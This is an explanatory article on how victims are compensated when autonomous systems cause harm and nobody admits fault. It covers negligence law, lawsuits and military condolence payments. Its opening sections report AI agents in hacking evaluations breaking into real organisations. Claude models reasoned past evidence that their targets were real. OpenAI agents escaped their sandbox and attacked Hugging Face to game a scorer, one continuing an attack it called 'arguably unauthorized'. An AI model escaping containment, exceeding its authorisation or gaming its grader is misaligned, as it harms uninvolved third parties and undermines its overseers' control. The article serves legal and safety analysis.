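# Compensation for Harm from Autonomous Systems When No One Admits Fault

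## How an AI agent's mistake leaves harm with no admitted wrongdoer

Compensation for accidental harm is the money or other amends that an injured person receives from whoever caused the injury, from an insurer or from a public fund. In most legal systems, the victim ordinarily has to show that someone acted carelessly, and the careless party pays. This is harder to show when an autonomous system causes the harm. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions with little or no human approval of each step, can harm a stranger although nobody told it to, and an automated weapon can fire on the wrong target. Makers and users then often deny fault or leave the question open. In comparable cases, many of which predate AI agents by decades, victims have still received money through voluntary payments, settlements between governments, and laws that make the operator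 of a dangerous activity pay regardless of how careful it was.

### Two incidents in July 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how versions of its AI model, Claude, broke into the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found that six had ended in a real intrusion, four of them against the same organisation. Each run was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. When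 the search for the hidden data led the models to real companies, they treated those companies as part of the exercise.

This is a mistaken inference, in which a system or person draws a false conclusion about the situation from the available evidence and then acts on it. Anthropic's view in July was that the models had reached their false conclusions "arguably reasonably", and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training that is supposed to make a model act as its developer intends.

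The models caused limited harm. In the most serious case, a model obtained login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it, including one at a security company unconnected with the exercise. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

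The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but this did not make it stop. In two runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, which published the software package, wrote early on that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that everything around it was staged, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. An internal research model realised late in its run that its target was not part of the exercise and stopped the attack.

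In September Anthropic withdrew much of its July interpretation. While assembling transcripts for an outside review, it had found a batch that its first search missed. The batch included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, bringing the total to seven runs. A far broader search afterwards found no other case as serious. Anthropic's researchers had also re-run the first three incidents from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence to see whether the model acted differently. Mythos 5 mostly continued when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model kept attacking in most of its re-runs, so its original decision to stop may have been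 luck. Anthropic now described two faults in the models, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

Those re-runs offer a way to test whether a mistake caused a harm, by correcting the mistake and seeing whether the system acts differently. By this test, Opus 4.7 acted largely on a false conclusion about whether it had permission, not about whether the target was real. Mythos 5's stated belief seems to have affected its actions much less. The victim's loss is the same in both cases, but a developer can more easily defend a false sentence in the instructions than a model that reasons its way past the evidence.

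On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, not a connection someone had left open. They then attacked Hugging Face to cheat on ExploitGym, the hacking test they had been set. OpenAI first explained that they wanted the solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups that OpenAI asked to examine the agents' behaviour, concluded that the agents could already produce passing answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). About 700 agents took part. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) includes extracts from their reasoning.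 In one, an agent describes the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then continues it for the sake of the goal.

The agents in this case also held a false belief. They were wrong about what OpenAI's scorer checked, so the intrusion gained them nothing. But Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in if the agents had been right, whereas nobody would have been harmed if the Claude models had been right about their surroundings. That is the practical difference between a system that pursues its goal past its limits and one that makes a mistaken inference, and the September findings on Mythos 5 indicate that it is a matter of degree.

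Experts disagreed about whether the agent in the OpenAI case had gone rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward said it had not: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended. For someone seeking payment, the dispute matters less than it seems, because OpenAI was in charge of both the instructions and the containment. The instructions come into question if the agents followed them, and the containment does if they did not.

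This can also happen without a hidden misconfiguration. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

### Where responsibility falls

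Several parties contributed to each of these events. The developer builds an AI model, and the deployer puts it to use. In the July case Anthropic was both. It trained the models, ran them without the safeguards it uses in its public products, and wrote the instructions, which contained a false statement about internet access and set no limits on where to search. Irregular supplied the environment and gave one fictional target a name that matched a real company's web domain. Neither firm noticed the open connection until late July. In the British case the deployer was a government institute, and in ordinary commercial use it would be a customer who knows little about how the model was trained. OpenAI could also blame the vendor whose software contained the flaw.

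The partners' accounts may also differ. Irregular was still conducting its own investigation when Anthropic published its findings, its spokesperson said in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out practices that the company had asked every outside tester of its less-guarded models to commit to. Testers should verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, state what is out of bounds, and monitor the runs as they happen. A written list of duties makes it easier to establish who failed in one, but victims of the earlier incidents had no such list to rely on.

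An AI model cannot itself compensate a victim. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that wherever the law has ruled on the status of AI systems, it classes them as objects, which have no rights or duties. The law normally traces harm caused by an object to a person, for instance through product liability for manufactured goods or strict liability for an owner's animals. When the harm traces back to no one, the event counts as an "act of god" and the victim bears the loss.

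Some philosophers and lawyers think that AI systems break this chain. Their argument goes back to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, who called the problem the responsibility gap. They argue that people are responsible for a machine when they control it and can predict what it will do. A learning system acts on what it picked up in training rather than on rules someone wrote, so its makers cannot predict the particular act that does the damage. In their view, the machine cannot properly be blamed either, so society must blame people for something they could not control or blame nobody. Alexander and her co-authors describe the gap more cautiously, as a difference between where responsibility is actually placed and where people think it belongs.

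The usual reply is that a human decision always lies behind the machine. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems, which act with great independence but have no legal personhood. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, drew a comparison for Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, to an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked and is responsible for what the tiger does, intended or not. On this view, foreseeing the kind of harm is enough for responsibility, even if nobody foresaw the particular act.

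The record of the two July incidents largely supports the reply. Anthropic itself listed checks that could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely, such as testing every path to the internet beforehand. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A month before that, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI also chose to give the agents a very large amount of computation and a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves during the incident, 93% came from those 198.

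But showing that someone made a decision does not show that they were at fault. By OpenAI's account, the people who responded to its July 5 security incident did not understand what the other team had seen in May, and each choice may look defensible given what the person making it knew. Part of the gap therefore remains, though it is more a gap in proof than in responsibility, because the knowledge that would make one person's conduct careless is spread among several people and the companies hold the documents. The gap should also narrow with time. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Google and Meta have since reported intrusions by their own models, so a developer will have difficulty arguing in 2027 that nobody could have expected one.

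### Why the parties avoid admitting fault

Both companies were fairly open about the facts, but neither accepted a legal duty to pay anyone in its July statement. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which commits it to repairs but leaves open whose responsibility it was. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the intruders and granted in August that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response, but neither acknowledgment is an admission of liability.

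Lawsuits are the most obvious reason for the restraint, because a defendant's own words can be used as evidence against it. American federal courts do not let a claimant use later safety improvements to prove negligence, and they give similar protection to offers to settle a disputed claim, but they do not protect a plain public admission of fault. A company can therefore make repairs and negotiate at much less risk than it can admit fault. OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks by the end of September, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

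Insurance also discourages companies from admitting fault. Liability policies commonly forbid the policyholder to admit liability or promise payment without the insurer's consent, and a company that breaks this condition may lose its cover. So even a manager who wants to apologise in full may have a contractual reason not to.

Precedent matters most to organisations that expect to be in the same position again. OpenAI said in July that it expected such incidents to become more common, and a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests must consider future claimants as well as the current one. Kovacs reported that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. A company that pays one victim because it owes the money partly concedes that it is liable.

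Finally, the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, carries criminal as well as civil liability (Alston & Bird, 2026). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) asks whether a company could be exposed under it when the intruder was an autonomous agent. Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in, a difficulty that *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) examines. Some of the experts Tucker consulted thought any criminal case would face an extremely high burden. That burden gives a company more reason to be guarded, because its statements about what its staff knew could supply the evidence a prosecutor lacks. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

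The rules may also change. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya saw a possible gap in the UK's 1990 computer misuse law, which leaves unclear whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US lawmakers and lawyers were debating whether to use the existing hacking statute, consumer-protection regulation or new federal law. A company that does not know which law will apply has little to gain from describing its conduct in legal terms.

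Not all of this reticence is tactical. Anthropic attributed its wording to a "blameless postmortem culture", the engineering practice of examining failures without assigning blame so that staff will speak freely about them. The parties may also not know why a system acted as it did. Anthropic's explanation of its models' actions changed within six weeks.

### Ways of paying, and six questions to put to each

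Ways of compensating victims differ mainly in how they treat fault. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the victim has to prove fault, usually against a defendant who denies it. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant took care, and legislatures and courts have mostly kept it for dangerous activities, defective products and some animals. A claims settlement ends a claim in return for payment, generally without any ruling on who was to blame. Governments also make such settlements with one another on behalf of their citizens. An ex gratia payment is one the payer makes voluntarily, without accepting a legal duty to pay. Armed forces have long made such payments to civilians they have harmed.

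Six questions make these arrangements comparable. The right-hand column shows how each stood for the organisations that the Claude models entered.

| Question | What the answer settles | The Anthropic incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event opens the way to payment: a careless act, the harm itself, or simply the payer's choice | Intrusions that nobody ordered, after a mix-up between two firms |
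| Proof | What the victim must show, and where the evidence is | Anthropic holds the transcripts |
| Payer | Whether developer, deployer, insurer, state or fund hands over the money | Anthropic, Irregular or both |
| Amount | How the sum relates to the loss, and whether a cap limits it | Clean-up costs, plus exposed data that is hard to price |
| Release | What the victim gives up, usually the right to bring any further claim | A release could cover one firm or both |
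| Disclosure | What the victim and the public learn about the cause | A published account and one full transcript |

Whether a victim has to prove fault can affect both how soon they are paid and how much they learn about what happened. A payer that doesn't have to admit anything may pay sooner but explain less. If the victim has to prove carelessness, payment may take years, but they can force the release of documents in the process.

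Victims cannot claim under any of these arrangements for an intrusion they do not know about, and the law currently requires little disclosure. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to report only "critical safety incidents". These are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception which materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face break-in. It disclosed that its agents had taken over a German wiki site and the coding platform RubyGems in May only after outside researchers found out. Hugging Face, which detected its intruder itself, has chosen not to sue.

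## What negligence law does with a mistaken inference

Someone harmed by a stranger's activity would ordinarily sue in negligence. A company could recover its clean-up costs from an AI developer only if it showed four things: that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached this duty by doing less than a careful firm would have done, that the breach caused the harm, and that the company suffered damage of a kind for which courts award money.

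Duty is the easiest element to prove. Under California's Civil Code, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, even if they have no contract with the victim. But courts tend to limit the duty to kinds of harm the defendant could foresee. A developer that has models practise hacking would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable, while a small firm could reasonably argue that it did not expect its AI office assistant to access a supplier's database.

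### Breach and the Hand formula

To prove breach, a victim usually has to name a precaution that the defendant should have taken. The best-known test of whether a precaution was due comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone there. He reduced the question to three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). An owner who omits the precaution is careless if

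B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight.

The same calculation can be done for the Claude tests, using an invented figure for the loss. Anthropic's first review found six intrusions in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If each had cost its victim $500,000, the expected loss would have been about $21 a run, or $3 million in total. A network check that prevented all six would have been worth up to $3 million and would surely have cost less. Paying an engineer to watch every run would probably have cost more than $21 a run, so on these figures the formula would not require it.

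The probability of harm, P, is the hardest quantity to establish. Courts look at what a careful developer would have estimated beforehand, but the logs that reveal the true rate exist only afterwards. An agent's mistake also comes at the end of a chain of events. Someone leaves a connection open, the search leads to a real company, and the model discounts the warning signs. A developer can plausibly judge each step unlikely and the combination negligible. The size of the loss, L, and the burden of precautions, B, are also open to argument. A model that reached a few hundred rows of data might have entered a hospital's systems instead, which raises L, and developers will count any delay to safety testing as part of B.

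When the numbers are this uncertain, courts often look at what others in the trade do. That helps a developer whose rivals all ran their tests the same way, but following common practice is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges that sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

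### Whose judgement a court would test

In these cases the model made the wrong inference, and a court cannot find a model careless. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two analogies that would make the deployer answer for the mistake. If a court likened the AI system to an employee, the deployer would bear the whole of its fault, as employers do for their staff. The court would then ask whether a careful person with the same evidence would have thought the target was fictional. If the court likened the system to a product, the lawyers would argue about its design, for instance whether the developer could have trained it to stop when the evidence was mixed. Courts can also treat an AI agent as a tool and examine the conduct of the people who decided to run it, including what they told it, how they contained it and whether anyone was watching.

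Whether a court treats the model as an employee or a tool can decide the case. If the model is like an employee, Anthropic's July view that its models had reasoned sensibly is a good defence, since a reasonable mistake is not negligent. If the model is a tool, the same view is closer to an admission, because a model that reasons sensibly to a false conclusion has probably received false information from someone. The September re-runs, in which Mythos 5 mostly carried on despite clearer evidence, weaken the defence and shift attention to the model's design. Most victims would do best to challenge the human decision, because a jury can understand an unchecked internet connection without expert evidence on how training shapes a model.

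A Canadian tribunal took this approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, without needing to know why the chatbot was wrong, and awarded about C$650 in damages. However, the decision does not bind other courts, and a false statement about a fare is much simpler to assess than an agent's choice of target.

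### Causation and damage

The victim also has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had taken the precaution. This is hard to prove with AI agents, because the same model in the same situation can act differently from one run to the next. Suppose that a model attacks in 80% of re-runs when its instructions contain no warning and in 50% when they do. The warning is worth having, but it would have prevented only 30 of every 80 attacks, or 37.5%, so the victim of any one attack could not show that the missing warning was probably the cause. A victim could show this for a missing network seal, because no attack gets out of a sealed network. Victims therefore have a better chance when the defendant failed to contain the model than when it failed to give the model proper instructions. They also depend on the developer for the evidence, because only the developer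 can re-run an unreleased model.

Many hacked companies would have most trouble with the damage element of a negligence claim, because courts compensate injury to people and property much more readily than purely financial loss. After a gas well near Los Angeles leaked for months in 2015 and 2016, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The California Supreme Court held in 2019 that they could not recover purely financial losses in negligence, partly because such losses spread with no obvious limit.

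The victim of an intrusion by an AI agent mostly loses staff time and the money spent replacing credentials and writing to customers. A company could claim property damage if the agent destroyed its files, but would find that harder if the agent only read them. American courts disagree about whether exposed personal data counts as harm before anyone misuses it.

### When an honest mistake is no excuse

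In negligence, a mistake bears on breach and is not a separate defence. People who act on a false belief are not careless if a reasonable person would have believed the same, but sincerity alone is not enough. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a hayrick that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The English court held that using his own best judgement did not excuse him.

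An older rule, for deliberate interference with someone's property, is stricter. In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), men hunting wolves in Illinois shot a dog that looked strikingly like one. The jury awarded its owner $50. The appeal court upheld the award and held that the hunters had to pay for their mistake although they had acted in good faith. It was enough that they had meant to shoot the animal in front of them. Under this rule even a reasonable mistake is no excuse. The reasoning is that one of two innocent people has to bear the loss, and it should be the one who chose to shoot.

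*Ranson* only partly fits the Claude incidents. The models set out to enter the systems they entered and, like the hunters, were wrong only about what the target was. But a court would look for a person who intended the contact. The hunters held the gun themselves, while Anthropic's staff intended an attack on a made-up company inside a sealed test. The closest parallel is the exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain, because the people who set the exercise had in effect given the model a real address.

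California has also narrowed the rule for computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent mass emails to Intel's staff against the company's wishes. The state's Supreme Court held that unwanted use of a computer system is a trespass only if it harms the system or how it works, or threatens to. An agent that only copies some data might well fall outside that definition.

### California's bar on the autonomy defence

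A developer might also argue that the agent's own choice broke the chain between the developer's conduct and the harm. California law bars this argument. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in 2025 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and it took effect on January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. It prevents any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*) from pleading that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

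The section does not make anyone liable. The plaintiff still has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and the defendant can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Anthropic and Irregular could each blame the other, for example. The bar may also be easy to get around. A developer that cannot argue that the agent acted by itself can still use much the same evidence to argue that no careful firm would have predicted what the agent did. How much the section helps victims will depend on how firmly judges separate the two arguments.

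### Whom jurors blame

Section 1714.46 restricts what defendants may argue, but jurors can think of the same arguments on their own. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 199 people in the United States, recruited online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases: a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, a deletion of business data and a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the system's user and the system itself. After the researchers told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, they divided the fault again among the other three. In a final round, they learned how their percentages would translate into money.

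Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI system at least once. Participants blamed it most often in the manuscript case (40% of verdicts) and the deleted-data case (37%), the two cases in which the researchers had made the deploying company a partial cause of the harm. One participant's reasoning resembled the autonomy defence. This participant gave the AI system 65% of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, believing it had not been directly involved.

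The participants then had to reassign this fault. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI system (73%), at least some of it went to the victim, the user or both. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a participant who scales up everyone's share in proportion also adds a little to the victim's. The victim or user received more blame than proportional scaling would have given them in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

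The effect on a single victim can be large. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Without the AI system, the victim's share rose to 25% and the deployer's fell to 30%. On a loss of $100,000, in a state that deducts the victim's share, that change cuts the award from $90,000 to $75,000. In the few states where any fault by the victim defeats the claim, the victim would get nothing either way.

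Participants rarely moved their percentages across a legal threshold once they saw the money at stake, and those who did gave other reasons. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest letting a victim collect the full award from any one defendant who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. They think this would protect victims without tempting juries to distort the facts.

Real jurors hear both sides and deliberate, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. A hacked company has also usually done less to invite blame than someone who falls for a scam. But OpenAI's agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials, and a defence lawyer would certainly bring that up.

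### Two suits over the Hugging Face attack

Neither of the two suits that followed the 2026 Hugging Face attack is a negligence claim. The New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29. The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking statute, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST brought it under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties sue over unlawful business practices. The anti-hacking statute applies to someone who knowingly enters a computer system without permission. LASST therefore alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz reported. It points to OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and give the agents tasks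 they could not solve as intended.

The need to prove knowledge is less of an obstacle for LASST than it would be in the Claude incidents, because LASST's complaint cites an OpenAI agent that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". A court would still have to decide whether an agent's knowledge counts as its developer's, which section 1714.46 does not settle. A model that mistakes a real company for a fictional one does not know that it lacks permission, so its mistaken inference might defeat a claim under a hacking statute even if the inference was unreasonable.

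LASST must also show that it lost its own money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar diversion of staff time as such a loss in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna, so the argument has some support. Bot Mutiny reported that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

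California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on November 16. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, which in law means an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law. The state does not have to prove what a particular victim lost under either theory.

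The state's allegations could still help a victim who sued for negligence later. According to the complaint, as described in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Some agents reached other organisations' employee records, which contained names, birth dates and addresses. A developer with that history cannot easily argue that P was close to zero, at least for the later incidents. But even a state can struggle to get the evidence. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says he received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

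OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. In a negligence case, the comparison with other labs would suggest that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but after *The T.J. Hooper* that is not a complete defense. The comparison would also show that the challenge was foreseeable. Both suits are at an early stage.

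### Remedies that do not pay the victim

LASST seeks an injunction and legal fees but no damages. California seeks an injunction, the profits from the practices it objects to, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argued that the public should not have "to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. But none of these remedies is designed to reimburse Hugging Face. An injunction changes what OpenAI does in future, and courts base an order to give up profits on what the defendant gained. Fines go to public treasuries and might be small. One violation for each of 80 incidents would bring fines of $200,000, although a court that counted every user OpenAI had misled would reach a far larger sum.

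Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman includes claims for negligence and strict liability and seeks damages, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But the suit concerns ChatGPT, not agents that broke into an outside company.

The European Commission may impose its own fines. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg formal investigations could open in December or January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents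 could still count as a failure to assess risk.

Such fines would not go to the hacked companies either. The Commission's proposed AI liability directive of 2022 would have helped people who sue over harm from AI systems. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, could have presumed that a proven fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so a European victim who sues for negligence still has to prove fault and causation under national law.

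## Ex gratia payments by armed forces

Civilians whom a foreign army injures by mistake usually cannot sue it. Victims of American combat operations abroad have almost no recourse in US courts, because the government has not waived its immunity for combat. International law gives them no right to compensation for harm that a lawful attack causes. Most of the money they have received has therefore been ex gratia payments, which are called condolence payments when armed forces make them. Solatia, a related and older form, are small sums that military units pay where it is customary to give money as a sign of sympathy after a death or injury.

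### From a report of harm to an offer of money

The process starts with a report from the unit that fired, or from relatives, journalists or a monitoring group. Military staff compare the report with strike logs, video and intelligence, and decide whether US forces probably caused the harm. If so, a commander decides whether to offer money. Under the Pentagon's 2020 policy, the senior officer in charge of each region of the world holds this power and can delegate it. The commander considers local custom, economic conditions and the aims of the mission. If the commander approves a payment, an officer offers it to the family as an expression of sympathy, without accepting legal responsibility.

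A family seeking an ex gratia payment does not have to prove that anyone was careless, but it depends on the military to confirm what happened. InterAction's *Making Amends for Civilian Harm* compares two counts of civilian deaths attributed to the US-led coalition in Syria in 2019. The monitoring group Airwars collected allegations of between 541 and 1,198 deaths, while the United States recognised 21. Some of the allegations may have been false, but the United States made no payments even for the 21 deaths it recognised.

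Accepting the money does not necessarily end a family's claim. CIVIC, an organisation that campaigns for civilians in war, pointed out that a payment does not relieve the US government of its obligations if the attack later proves unlawful. Other payers have required some civilians in war zones to sign a release before receiving support, according to Articles of War's *Compensation for Bereaved Families During Armed Conflict* (2023).

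### Who qualifies

Congress at first authorised these payments country by country, starting with Afghanistan in 2012 and later adding Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Libya and Yemen. Section 1213 of the 2020 defence authorisation act created a general authority of up to $3 million a year. It covers property damage, injury and death "incident to the use of force" by US forces, by a coalition that includes them, or by a military organisation supporting either. The Pentagon implemented the section through an interim policy in June 2020 and gave itself until February 2022 to replace that policy with a permanent one.

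The policy sets standard amounts, so families and their advocates know roughly what to expect. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, welcomed this but called the amounts far too low. It argued that the United States could afford to pay survivors more than the cost of the munition that killed their relatives.

Under the policy, recipients must be "friendly to the United States", a condition that comes from the act and that the policy does not define. CIVIC urged commanders to assume that civilians meet this condition. The policy also excludes anyone who took part in the fighting or accepted the risks of supporting military operations.

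Excluding fighters from payment is a particular problem when soldiers mistake a civilian for one. If they shoot a farmer because they believe he is an insurgent, the same belief makes his family ineligible until the military admits the error. An automated targeting system would make this worse if its classification of the victim stayed on file as evidence. Just Security recommended giving civilians the benefit of the doubt when there is no definitive information.

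The policy also describes payments as "rare" during conventional combat and forbids them to residents of an area whose population as a whole is at war with the United States. Just Security objected that the ban treats an entire civilian population as the enemy.

### Why the Foreign Claims Act rarely helps

The United States has a separate law for accidents that its forces cause abroad. In 1917 General John Pershing, who commanded the American forces in Europe, asked for money to pay French people injured by army vehicles. His office processed more than 51,000 claims by the end of the war, according to *The costs of war* (Gregory, 2019). Congress made the practice permanent in 1942 with the Foreign Claims Act, which lets military commissions award up to $100,000 to foreign civilians harmed by negligent, wrongful or criminal acts of US personnel.

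The Act does not cover harm from combat. A family can claim if a soldier fires a weapon by accident or causes a road crash, but not if a bomb misses its target. In 2003 the crew of a US helicopter killed an Iraqi man fishing on the Tigris, because they thought he was an insurgent. The military rejected his family's claim for his death as combat-related, but paid them $3,500 for his boat, which had drifted away and sunk after soldiers failed to tie it up.

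The same distinction would apply to harm from autonomous systems. The Act could cover a pedestrian run over by a driverless army truck. It would not cover harm from an automated weapon that fired on the wrong car in combat, where a condolence payment is often the only money available.

### What the United States has paid

Gregory estimated that coalition forces spent more than $50 million on condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan. Nobody kept a running total, and a military spokesperson admitted that the numbers were "muddled". The table gives the figures Gregory collected and InterAction's figures for 2019.

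| Period | Payments |
|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | More than $29 million in condolence payments and about $1.9 million in solatia, in Iraq and Afghanistan |
| 2010 | More than $3.7 million in "battle damage repairs" to Afghans |
| 2011 | Nearly $12 million in "battle damage repairs" to Afghans |
| 2011–2013 | 953 condolence payments in Afghanistan, totalling $2.7 million |
| 2014–2016 | A further $1.2 million |
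| 2019 | 401 payments to Afghans and six to Iraqis |

The sums up to 2016 come to roughly Gregory's total, but they leave out several years and may count some payments from 2011 twice. Payments for individual victims were small and uneven. In the 2011–2013 records, the average payment for a death was $3,426, while one man received $145.90 for his son. Another Afghan had received $3,000 for the deaths of his wife and daughter together.

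The strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on October 3, 2015, which killed 42 people, led to an unusually full response. The crew of an AC-130 gunship mistook the hospital, a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières, for a Taliban-held building 400 metres away. They then mistook people running out for fleeing fighters and shot at them too. Hospital staff alerted the military headquarters in Kabul as soon as the attack began, but an electrical fault prevented headquarters from contacting the aircraft directly, and the aircraft kept firing for another half hour.

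The military at first denied that the hospital had been the target. It later attributed the strike to human error, equipment failure and the high pace of operations, and disciplined 16 people. It made more than 170 condolence payments, paying $6,000 for a death and $3,000 for a serious injury. President Obama apologised to the head of Médecins Sans Frontières and offered $5.7 million towards rebuilding the hospital.

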